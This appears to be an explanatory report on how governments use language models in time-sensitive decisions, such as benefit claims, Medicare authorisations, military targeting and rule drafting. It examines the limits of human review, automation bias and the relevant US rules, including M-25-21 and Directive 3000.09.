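# Language models in time-sensitive government decisions, and how they are reviewed and audited

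## What these decisions are and what checks can be put on them

A large language model (LLM) is a computer model, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in response to a written request (a prompt). Governments have begun to use LLMs to help prepare decisions about public money, individual claims and military force. Some of these decisions are time-sensitive, meaning that they lose their value or miss a deadline set by law or by order if officials make them late. Usually the model finds, summarises, ranks or recommends and a person formally decides, an arrangement called decision support. How well this arrangement protects against errors depends a good deal on how much time the person has and on what other checks exist for the errors the person misses.

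### Minutes, legal deadlines and political orders

The shortest time limits are set by events, and no rule can extend them. An officer deciding whether to strike a moving vehicle, or a dispatcher choosing where to send the only free ambulance, has minutes at most. All testing of the system therefore has to happen beforehand, and a reviewer cannot undo a strike afterward.

Benefit claims and medical authorisations have legal deadlines, usually of days or weeks. A medical authorisation is a payer's decision, before treatment, on whether it will cover the cost. CMS, the US agency that runs the public health insurance programme Medicare, requires payers covered by its rule to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven calendar days (CMS, 2024). Since January 2026, CMS has also run a trial called WISeR, in which technology companies review requests for a short list of Medicare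 services in six states. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (CMS, 2026) typically gives the companies three days per request, or two if delay could endanger the patient's life or health. CMS says the companies use AI and machine learning but does not specify language models, so WISeR is evidence only about deadlines and review arrangements. A late answer does harm because it keeps a patient waiting, but it is still worth giving, and a patient or doctor can contest a wrong one.

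Other deadlines exist only because a political leader has ordered them. President Trump set one on February 26, 2025 in Executive Order 14222, *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Cost Efficiency Initiative* (Federal Register, 2025). Each agency head had 30 days to review all existing contracts and grants within the order's scope and, where appropriate and lawful, to terminate or modify them. The order excluded military and law enforcement spending and direct assistance to individuals. It does not mention AI. The limit was 30 days regardless of how many grants an agency had. Nothing outside the government required that deadline, and the president could have moved it, but an official with files still to review on day 29 was in much the same position as one facing a statutory deadline.

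### Where a language model enters

Searching and summarising are the most basic uses. In *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), an article in ETHOS, a journal of Singapore's Civil Service College, the Harvard computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman treat search as easier to control, because an agency can measure how often the answers are wrong and can pair the model with documents that staff have already vetted. Summaries are harder to control because they always leave things out, and whether an omission matters depends on what the reader needs the summary for. Their example is a case worker who relies on a summary of a person's history. If the summary omits that the person supports a relative with a severe chronic illness, the case worker may misjudge how much time and money the person has, without seeing any sign that something is missing.

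A model can also rank files, by urgency or by apparent merit. Ranking looks like office housekeeping, but under a deadline it can settle the outcome, since staff may never reach the bottom of the list. A recommendation is more openly a part of the decision: approve, refuse, cancel. Last comes the drafting of the decision itself with its reasons. Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models*, sets out how this could work for a building permit:

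1. The applicant files the documents electronically in a standard format.
2. The authority feeds them into the system.
3. The LLM drafts a complete decision with an explanation.
4. An official checks the draft and issues it, alters it or writes a different decision.

The third step can be designed in two ways. In one, the LLM writes the letter freely, and what it writes determines whether the applicant gets the permit. In the other, a separate component, such as a set of fixed rules, determines the outcome and the LLM only writes the explanation. The official at step four may see the same kind of letter either way, but the possible errors differ. In the second design, the LLM may write a fluent justification for an outcome it had no part in reaching.

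Most of the time saved comes from this last use, because the official assesses a decision that already exists instead of finding the relevant facts in a long file and building a decision from them. The quality of the assessment therefore matters much more than it did before.

### How it differs from image recognition and scoring

Public debate tends to group all these systems under "AI", though they fail in different ways. An image-recognition model labels what is in a picture, and older scoring models turn facts about a person into a number, such as a risk of fraud. Both have narrow outputs. Doshi-Velez and Glassman give the example of counting kinds of traffic in video of a road junction, where the footage is messy but engineers can still describe the possible errors sensibly and predict before use how the system will respond. An LLM's responses are harder to predict because nobody can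 list in advance all the documents that officials will ask it to summarise.

The reviewer's task changes too. A person reviewing a risk score had to judge whether one output was correct. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that a person reviewing an LLM's output must evaluate open-ended text that often has no single correct answer, and must catch invented content that reads as fact. Pesch adds that general-purpose models often give different answers to the same prompt, sometimes different in substance, so a model given the same permit file twice might grant the permit on one run and refuse it on the next.

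Pesch counters that a bare score is opaque, whereas an official can check every sentence of a drafted decision against the facts and the law. An official who does so and agrees can adopt the reasons, and how the model arrived at them no longer matters. This argument is sound but incomplete, because the reasons stated in the draft are not what caused the model to produce it. An LLM composes word by word from statistical patterns, and a refusal that looks lawful could be partly due to the applicant's street or surname. Only someone who goes back to the file can fully check the text.

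A single system may contain all three kinds of model. In a targeting platform, for example, image recognition might label an object in drone video as a launcher, a scoring model might put it near the top of a list, and an LLM might write the paragraph that the officer reads. If the label is wrong, the officer would have to look at the video to find the error, because even a careful reading of the paragraph would not reveal it.

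### The four checks

In human review, a person checks a model's output before anyone acts on it, or afterwards while the action can still be corrected. Human review takes several forms, which official documents often do not distinguish.

Under case-by-case approval, a person approves or rejects each output before it takes effect. The requirement may cover only some outcomes. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinician must review every refusal, but CMS wants approvals to be automatic wherever possible, so a wrong approval may take effect without human review. Requests that the companies dismiss as duplicates or for missing data get no review of medical need.

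With sampling, staff read only some of the outputs. They can spend more time on each one they read and estimate the model's error rate, but most individual errors go uncorrected.

Review on appeal begins when the affected person objects. In WISeR, doctors may resubmit a refused request any number of times and may ask to discuss it with a clinician, and patients keep the right to appeal a denied claim. An appeal lets a new reviewer examine the case, but it only helps people who know that something went wrong and have the means to object, which excludes the target of a strike.

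Stopping the system affects all the decisions it is used for, not just one file. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to do this, as well as disregard or override a single output. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers should also understand the system's limits and interpret its output correctly. Stopping the system is of little use if nobody has noticed a pattern of errors, or if the office can no longer do the work by hand before the deadline.

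The other three checks do not depend on the reviewer's attention at the moment of decision.

- **Logging** means keeping a stored record of what the model was asked, what it saw, what it answered and what the person then did. The 2025 executive order had agencies build a system to record a written justification for each payment under a contract or grant. It had no matching requirement for terminations.
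- **Evaluation** means testing a model or a whole system on set tasks, before or during use. Doshi-Velez and Glassman regard advance tests of summaries as useful in one direction only: a bad result is a warning, but a good one does not justify confidence in what the model will do with the next file.
- **External audit** is an examination by a body outside the team that runs the system, such as a court, a national audit office or an inspector general (a watchdog office within a US federal agency that reports to the agency's head and to Congress).

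The independence an auditor needs is partly a matter of degree. CMS audits the WISeR companies' rulings, which need outside review because the companies earn a percentage of the savings from their reviews. CMS is separate from the companies, but it designed WISeR and has an interest in the trial's success, so an inspector general would be a more independent judge of the trial as a whole.

Human review is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag. The AI Act defines the term more narrowly, as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" (*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online copy). The case worker with the incomplete summary shows why the wider definition is needed, because her mistake was failing to look for something missing from the summary rather than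 accepting bad advice.

### Time per case and errors that pass

Two small formulas connect the deadline to the errors. The first gives the time a reviewer can spend:

Time per case = reviewers × minutes available ÷ cases

The second uses the catch rate, which is the share of the model's errors that the reviewer notices and corrects:

Errors that pass = cases × model error rate × (1 − catch rate)

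In a hypothetical benefit office, four reviewers share 400 files with LLM-drafted decisions, and each has 1,500 minutes for review before a legal deadline. The model makes an error in 5% of the files, and the reviewers catch 60% of the errors. Then the number of files doubles, the office hires nobody, and the hurried reviewers catch only 40%.

| | 400 files | 800 files, same staff |
|---|---|---|
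| Minutes per file | 15 | 7.5 |
| Files with a model error (5%) | 20 | 40 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 12 | 16 |
| Errors that pass | 8 | 24 |

The number of files has doubled, and the number of errors that reviewers miss has tripled, from eight to 24. If the catch rate had stayed at 60%, they would have missed 16; the other eight are due to the lower catch rate. A manager who counted only corrections would see an improvement, from 12 to 16. To keep missed errors at eight, reviewers would have to catch 80% of errors in half the time per file, or the model's error rate would have to fall to 2.5% and the catch rate return to 60%.

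The drop to 40% is an assumption chosen for the example, and only experiments with reviewers can show how much time pressure changes catch rates. The second formula is also crude. It counts a misspelt name and a wrongful refusal as one error each, and it leaves out correct drafts that a reviewer spoils. But it does show how many errors sampling can miss. If the office went back to 400 files and read one in four, each of those files would get an hour. Even if the reviewers caught every error in them, they would find on average five of the 20, and the other 15 would pass.

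### What a signature shows

Many rules on human review amount to requiring a named person to approve the output. Mitchell and colleagues argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention. Their position paper is about AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little human involvement, so it is better evidence that approval fatigue happens than of how much it happens in a benefit office.

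Pesch raises a similar worry on legal grounds. EU data protection law distinguishes a person who is meaningfully involved in a decision from one who is only formally involved. She accepts that an official may issue an LLM's draft unchanged and still have reasoned about it. She also concedes that such cases will be hard to distinguish in practice from decisions that were in effect fully automated, and that convincing drafts may make automation bias worse. Elsewhere she supposes that officials would likely find and correct all errors, but she offers no measurement to support this.

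In the invented office, a signature is weak evidence that the reviewer checked the draft. Perfect reviewers would change 20 of the 400 drafts and sign the other 380 (95%) unchanged. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors would change 12 and sign 388 (97%) unchanged, and reviewers who read nothing would sign all 400 unchanged. For most files, all three groups would leave identical paperwork.

An agency needs other evidence to tell them apart. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or fail to rise when cases become more complex. An agency could also have reviewers record their own view before they see the model's. The most direct test is to estimate the reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors among the drafts and counting how many they find. The agency would have to remove any errors they miss before the letters go out. Mitchell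 and colleagues admit that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start working to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that the agency times each file can leave it open for fifteen minutes without reading it.

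## Where governments use language models for urgent decisions

The US federal inventory of AI uses is the closest thing to an official list of these decisions. Agencies use it to describe the systems they are planning, testing or running, and those they have retired. They do not sort the list by urgency, and the armed forces and intelligence agencies are exempt from it. Public evidence of military use comes mostly from officials' statements, user counts and press reports.

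### The US inventory

In 2025, 41 US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). They labeled 445 of these (12.3%) high-impact, which means the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effect. The label depends on a decision's consequences rather than its urgency, so it may cover decisions that take months and leave out urgent ones.

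The US federal list of AI uses grew fast in 2025, but sources differ on how much. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the growth at nearly 70%. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* shows the total more than doubling, because it starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, a few hundred fewer than FedScoop's figure implies. Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's reporting had changed but its activities had not. By Global Government Forum's count, only 1,818 entries, about half the total, describe something an agency had deployed or was piloting.

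It is harder to tell how many of the systems are language models. The best figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 of 571 AI uses in 2023 to 282 of 1,110 in 2024, or from about 6% to 25%. Generative AI includes software that makes images and sound, so the share for language models alone would be somewhat lower. The headline figures for 2025 don't show what share of uses are generative, or how many of the 445 high-impact uses involve a language model.

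### Military planning and intelligence

The Maven Smart System, built by the contractor Palantir, is the US military's main data and targeting platform. It combines several kinds of AI, including an LLM. On September 22, 2026, Pentagon official James Mazol said that more than 100,000 people were using it, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol linked the growth to the air campaign against Iran, in which the military used Maven to help select targets.

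Most of those users may have nothing to do with targets. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October 2026 and has staff file their situation reports in it. The total counts a budget analyst and a targeting officer as one user each, and it does not show how many users ever use the LLM.

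Officials say the military uses Maven to process about 6 million pages a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). They do not say what kind of software does the processing, so the use of a language model is unconfirmed. If a person needed two minutes per page, reading a day's pages would take 25,000 people working eight hours each. Anything that reaches an officer from these pages has therefore already gone through a selection that no human reviewer could repeat in full.

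The most detailed account of urgent staff work comes from US Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves troops and cargo for the whole military. When the Iran campaign began, Transcom put data scientists on the floor of its operations centre, and they built about 33 tools in two weeks. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, describes two of the tools, both running inside Maven (LLM unconfirmed, though both produce written summaries):

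- One tool searched incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect Transcom, such as cables about restrictions on bases or overflight. Its user was the command's political adviser, who would otherwise have had to go through hundreds of pages.
- The other reviewed 24 hours of data on aircraft and cargo. Each morning the commander could ask what had happened and get a summary in about 15 seconds, including how many movements were late. Transcom's AI chief, Ryan Samuelson, said that this used to take four or five people hours.

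The commander still decides what to move and where. The flight summary is easier to check than the cable summary because staff can recount late flights from the underlying data. If the cable tool leaves out a cable about a closed airspace, the adviser sees nothing wrong, just like the case worker with the incomplete summary. Samuelson wanted a first working version of each tool within 24 hours, which left little time to test for omissions.

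About half of the 33 tools are still in use, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). The article notes that every figure comes from Samuelson and that nobody has reported an independent check. It also says that in July he told another magazine about AI agents that assessed airfields after Spain blocked access early in the campaign, though it is unconfirmed whether these agents used a language model. That would be a more urgent use than a morning summary, because aircraft needed somewhere to land.

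Brookings cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that the Defense Department used Claude, Anthropic's LLM, through its contract with Palantir to help with the attack on Venezuela in which US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. Brookings does not say, where it cites this reporting, what Claude did or who checked its output.

### The military's general chatbot service

Far more people use GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to give its staff commercial chatbots. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it began with Google's Gemini and that by September 2026 the Pentagon was also giving staff ChatGPT and Grok, all of which are confirmed LLMs. Officials have given a series of user figures, which do not all count the same thing (DefenseScoop, 2026; ExecutiveGov, *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT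 to GenAI.mil*, 2026; the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), 2026; Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

| Date | Figure | What officials counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | AI users in the department | DefenseScoop |
| February 2026 | Over 1 million | People who had used the platform in its first two months | ExecutiveGov |
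| June 12, 2026 | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" | DefenseScoop |
| Mid-2026 | Over 1.6 million | People who had used the platform in its first six months | CDAO |
| September 2026 | Over 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

The two figures from the middle of the year are hard to reconcile, because 1.5 million people using AI every day would mean that nearly everyone who had ever tried GenAI.mil had become a daily user. The official who gave the June figure was probably counting everyone who had used it at least once. In February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) gave a higher figure, describing the platform as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel", which is roughly the number of personnel with access.

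Whatever the correct number of users, it is weak evidence of how much the platform is used for urgent decisions, because it doesn't distinguish urgent planning from routine office work. The platform's version of ChatGPT is for unclassified work, and OpenAI lists mostly office tasks for it, such as summarising policy, drafting procurement documents and preparing compliance checklists. OpenAI also lists research and planning, which could matter a great deal in a crisis.

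### Emergency calls, disasters and health care

The federal inventory's counts do not confirm any use of LLMs in emergency calls or disaster response. The inventory covers only federal agencies, but cities, counties and states answer most emergency calls in the United States. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, is part of the Department of Homeland Security, whose headline numbers do not show how many entries concern disasters.

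Health care is much better represented. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses. One is called "Summarization of Clinical Data" (LLM unconfirmed), according to Government Executive (2026). The title suggests a tool that condenses a patient's record for a clinician, who would still choose the treatment. It doesn't show whether the clinician has a week before an appointment or a few minutes in an emergency room. The VA also gives its health staff general-purpose chatbots, which its inspector general has examined.

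The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists 447 AI uses, more than any other agency, but marks very few as high-impact. FedScoop found this surprising for a department responsible for public health. The clearest time limits in the field are in the WISeR trial, run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a part of HHS. The trial allows two or three days per request, though it is unconfirmed whether it uses a language model.

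### Benefits, immigration and policing

The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, lists 17 AI uses that support service delivery and benefits processing, just over half of its total. Brookings gives the number but not the kind of AI, so it is unconfirmed whether any of them use language models. The count also doesn't show the scale of each use, which could be anything from a pilot in a single office to a tool that handles every claim in the country.

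Immigration uses are even harder to identify. Homeland Security classes 86 of its uses (36%) as law enforcement, but that total does not distinguish border searches from decisions on applications (LLM unconfirmed). In Britain, the Home Office has tested LLM tools that summarise asylum interviews and search policy documents for the officials who decide the claims.

The Justice Department classes 170 of its AI uses (54%) as law enforcement. The FBI alone has 50 uses, nine of them high-impact, including facial recognition, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. High-impact AI, such as facial recognition, is often not a language model.

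### Reading the states' audits

One confirmed use of an LLM is in fraud control. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced in 2026 that it would use ChatGPT and other AI tools to analyse audit reports from all 50 states on an ongoing basis, according to AP. States, local governments, universities and nonprofits must file an audit each year if they spend at least $1 million in federal money. The tools cover audits of programmes that HHS funds, including Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes), research grants and addiction services. Recipients that fail to file an audit or to resolve the problems in it could lose funding.

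Gustav Chiarello, the HHS official in charge, said that until now each audit "lands with a thud and no one does anything about it". If he is right, the government is usually no worse off when ChatGPT overlooks a problem in an audit than it was when nobody read the audit. But if ChatGPT reports a problem that the auditor never described, a state or a clinic may have to defend itself against a charge that nobody would otherwise have made.

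When AP asked about safeguards against mistakes, Chiarello replied that officials were evaluating public reports, not uncovering new information. That is only a partial answer, because a model can misread a public document as easily as a private one. Public reports do help recipients, who can compare the accusation with the audit if HHS shows which passage it relied on. AP does not report a deadline for recipients to respond or say who reviews the model's findings before HHS acts on them. These details matter more if other departments adopt the method, as Chiarello has been urging them to do.

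HHS's Administration for Children and Families also reported using two AI tools to identify job descriptions and grants that conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity programmes, according to FedScoop, though it is unconfirmed whether the tools use language models. The time pressure on this work is closer to that of the 30-day review of contracts and grants that the president ordered in 2025.

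### Drafting federal rules

Rule-making is slow by comparison. An agency normally publishes a proposal, invites public comments, responds to the significant ones and issues a final rule, which a court can strike down. Pressure to speed it up comes mostly from political leaders. In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, proposed using an LLM to rescind half of all federal regulations. In 2026, the Department of Transportation was reportedly planning to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules, and called the project the "point of the spear" of federal AI use. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, and several agencies are developing tools that sort public comments, but it is unconfirmed whether any of these tools use LLMs.

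These examples come from *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026), which relies on earlier reporting for the transport plan. The plan is evidence that officials intend to have Gemini write rules, not that they have issued one it wrote. If the plan goes ahead, agency officials will still formally propose and adopt each rule.

Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, argues that an agency should not use an LLM where checking the output takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one court case by reading the case, but would have to redo the research to check that the rule is consistent with all relevant precedent. He concludes that an agency should have the model produce only as much text as staff can properly review.

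Ascher considers comment sorting a borderline case. Thousands of people may comment on one proposal, and staff cannot verify a summary without rereading all the comments. He suggests having the model summarise the comments on an old rule and comparing the result with the agency's analysis from the time. This would measure how often the model misses important objections to past rules, but the next proposal may attract different kinds of comments.

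He also compares the model with a junior employee, whose work senior officials have always had to check. The comparison is only partly reassuring. A supervisor learns over time which junior lawyer is careless with citations, but it is harder to learn which mistakes to expect from a model whose answers vary from one run to the next.

### Outside the United States

There is little evidence from other countries. The UK government publishes algorithmic transparency records, in which public bodies describe individual tools. These records can be more useful than a total count because they may cover what a tool does and what the official does afterwards, but they do not show how common urgent uses are.

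In March 2025 Britain's chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told the main regulators that they would face targets and twice-yearly reviews to make their decisions faster. *Government Pressure on Regulators Could Prompt Premature AI Adoption* (2025), by the law firm Jenner & Block, predicted that regulators might turn to AI to meet the targets and that people would challenge the resulting decisions in court. The firm named no regulator that had turned to AI for this reason, and the use of language models is unconfirmed.

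We found no official record confirming that Canada, Australia, the EU, Ukraine or Israel has used an LLM in a time-sensitive decision. This is only weak evidence that they haven't, because armies seldom publish what software they use, and Ukraine and Israel have both fought wars since LLMs became widely available.

### What the records leave out

Secrecy accounts for the largest gap in the public record. GAO left the Defense Department out of its count of generative AI uses because the department is exempt from public inventory reporting. The Justice Department reports its uses, but says its list is incomplete because laws and policies restrict what it can share. Brookings says the inventory also omits AI that DOGE deployed, so a tool DOGE staff used to cancel grants or contracts might never appear.

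Agencies' use of ordinary chatbots is nearly invisible for a different reason. The White House budget office (OMB) considered it impracticable for agencies to describe every use of commercial AI software, so under its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) they certify common uses of such products in bulk. For example, in the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), the entry for writing first drafts with AI consists of a "Y", the product name (Microsoft's Copilot) and an estimate of 1 to 100 users. A reader cannot tell whether those people were drafting newsletters or findings in a trade case. These tools are widespread. An OMB official said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

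The records also don't show whether an output changed a decision. The high-impact label is the closest indicator, but it depends on an agency's own judgement that the AI was a principal basis for the outcome. Agencies decided that 110 uses they had presumed to be high-impact were not, and many said this was because the AI was not the principal basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it is often hard to determine whether AI was the principal basis when a system informs a person who then decides. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process.

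Her objection is strongest where a tool sets the order of work. Brookings found 32 uses that had a risk label in 2024 and lost it in 2025. They include machine-learning tools that triage threats at FBI field offices, though it is unconfirmed whether these use language models. An agent who reads a report and decides to open a case can truthfully say that the ranking was not the basis for the decision. But the same ranking may have left another report unread until it was too late to act on it.

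## What laws and policies require

When a civilian agency in the United States labels an AI use high-impact, it must test the system, assess its effects and give the people affected a way to appeal. These duties don't apply if the agency decides that the use is not high-impact. The rules are set out in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), a memorandum usually cited as M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued on April 3, 2025. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and, as Brookings notes, merged that document's separate categories for AI affecting rights and AI affecting safety into one.

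### The duties in M-25-21

The high-impact label depends on whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal or other significant effect. The effect can be on a person's civil rights or privacy; access to government services, insurance, housing or jobs; health and safety; critical infrastructure; or strategic assets. Because the phrase is "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", a decision can have several, and the AI's output need not be the only or the main one. The memorandum also says that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so adding human approval does not by itself remove the label.

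For each high-impact use, the agency must:

1. Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. An agency with no access to the model itself, which is common with commercial chatbots, may send it queries and observe the answers.
2. Write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
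3. Monitor the system in use, with periodic human review where feasible, and watch for changes in the system or in how staff use it.
4. Train and assess the people who operate it.
5. Ensure human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

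The fifth duty is the vaguest because it sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. An agency could probably meet all seven duties without measuring whether its reviewers notice mistakes, although such measurement would fit naturally under the duty to assess operators.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they were following these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

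An agency can use high-impact AI without following all the practices if it runs a pilot or gets a waiver. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the agency's chief AI officer must certify it. Only the chief AI officer can grant a waiver, after finding in writing that a requirement would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency with a legal deadline in two weeks and a month of testing to do could easily argue that the testing is such an impediment.

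The officer must base each waiver on a risk assessment of the specific system, report it to OMB within 30 days, and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must publish a summary of the waiver where the law allows. But the waiver does not need OMB's approval, and the memorandum also gives the same officer the job of championing AI in the agency.

### A chatbot that drafts a benefit denial

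Suppose an official in a federal benefits office uses a chatbot to prepare a letter refusing a claim. A refusal clearly has a legal effect on the claimant, so the classification depends on whether the chatbot's output is a principal basis for it. The memorandum does not define "principal basis", and the answer seems to vary with how the official works:

| What the official does | What the chatbot supplies | Principal basis? |
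|---|---|---|
| Uploads the file, asks for a decision and a letter, and signs it | The outcome, the reasons and the wording | Yes, on any natural reading |
| Reads the chatbot's summary instead of the file, then decides | The facts | Probably |
| Reads the file and the summary, then decides | Some of the facts, and perhaps the emphasis | Arguable |
| Reads the file, decides to refuse, then asks for a letter | The wording | Probably not |

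M-25-21 lists purposes for which AI is presumed to be high-impact, including deciding requests for critical federal benefits. But the list applies only to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so it doesn't resolve a dispute over whether a system plays that role. An agency can accept that benefit decisions are on the list and still argue that its chatbot isn't covered because it only helps with the writing.

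The agency itself decides whether a listed use is high-impact. An "appropriate agency official" who concludes that it is not must notify the chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can overturn that conclusion at any time and must give it to OMB on request, and the agency must publish a summary where the law allows. The memorandum gives the claimant no procedure for contesting the classification. Agencies have used this power often, reclassifying 110 presumed high-impact uses in 2025.

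It is also hard to verify how an official works. An official who works as the last row describes at the start of the year may work as the first row describes by December, when the backlog has grown, and the signed letters will look the same. The agency may not have considered which row applies if it bought the chatbot for general office work and certified "writing first drafts" as a common commercial use. A cautious agency would assume the first row applies unless its software makes the official record a decision before the chatbot writes anything.

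Departments can add their own rules. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which decides immigration applications and disaster aid, prohibits staff from relying solely on AI output to deny government benefits. This is much weaker than a rule covering any decision for which AI output is a principal basis, because an official who only glances at the AI's draft can say she also used her own judgement. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, a 2026 revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement of the policy, including its prohibitions. The officer must document the reasons and cannot waive laws or government-wide policy, so M-25-21 would still apply to a high-impact use.

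### Weapons and the software that recommends targets

M-25-21 does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system. Under US law, these systems include those used for intelligence or for commanding forces, so the memorandum almost certainly does not cover a targeting platform such as Maven.

The main military rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*. The current version took effect on January 25, 2023 and was the first major update since 2012 (Scharre, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has never had a clear definition (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

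The directive's strictest procedure applies to some autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Under this procedure, senior officials must review a weapon before it enters the acquisition process and again before the military uses it, in addition to the checks that every weapon goes through. War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, notes that the policy has no general rule requiring a human to be "in the loop", that is, to approve each attack, although officials and commentators often cite one.

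Suppose software reads intelligence reports and proposes twelve sites to strike. An officer picks three, and an aircraft drops a guided bomb on each. The software does not engage targets itself, so the department could well decide that it is not a weapon system and that the directive does not cover it. Treating the software and the bomb as one system would make little difference. The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it points out possible targets to an operator who selects which ones to attack, and semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior reviews.

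This classification would be the same whether the officer studied each site for an hour or approved all three in a minute. The directive applies according to who formally selects the target, so it is poorly suited to controlling software whose main risk is that the officer selects whatever it recommends. The officer is still bound by the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and the software may still go through ordinary testing. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Congress also ordered the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, as part of the defence act for fiscal 2026. That duty could apply to an LLM whether or not it is part of a weapon.

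Even for weapons, the senior reviews have seldom mattered in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson's reported 2019 statement that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. It also criticises a provision that lets senior officials waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". Other exemptions apply where people have the least time to decide. DefenseScoop (2023) lists one for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks by intercepting objects such as missiles. This exemption is reasonable, since nobody can deliberate over each missile in a salvo, and the weapons it covers do not target people. Urgency is a much weaker reason to waive a review that takes place months before anyone uses the weapon.

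### Changes under way in 2026

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and its report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter describes humans initiating actions in current practice and, in the future, "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the chapter does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing a practice, which the department could change without violating Directive 3000.09.

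The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to a Spanish version of the same report, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to be public. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update because there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

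Congress could also write the rules into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 that would codify the directive's review process and add to it. Arms Control Association reports that covered systems would have to:

- let human operators supervise them and intervene or stop them;
- include fail-safes that allow manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
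- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The draft would also create a repository for failures and near misses and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Part of the text comes from Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) covers his provision on keeping human authority over lethal force.

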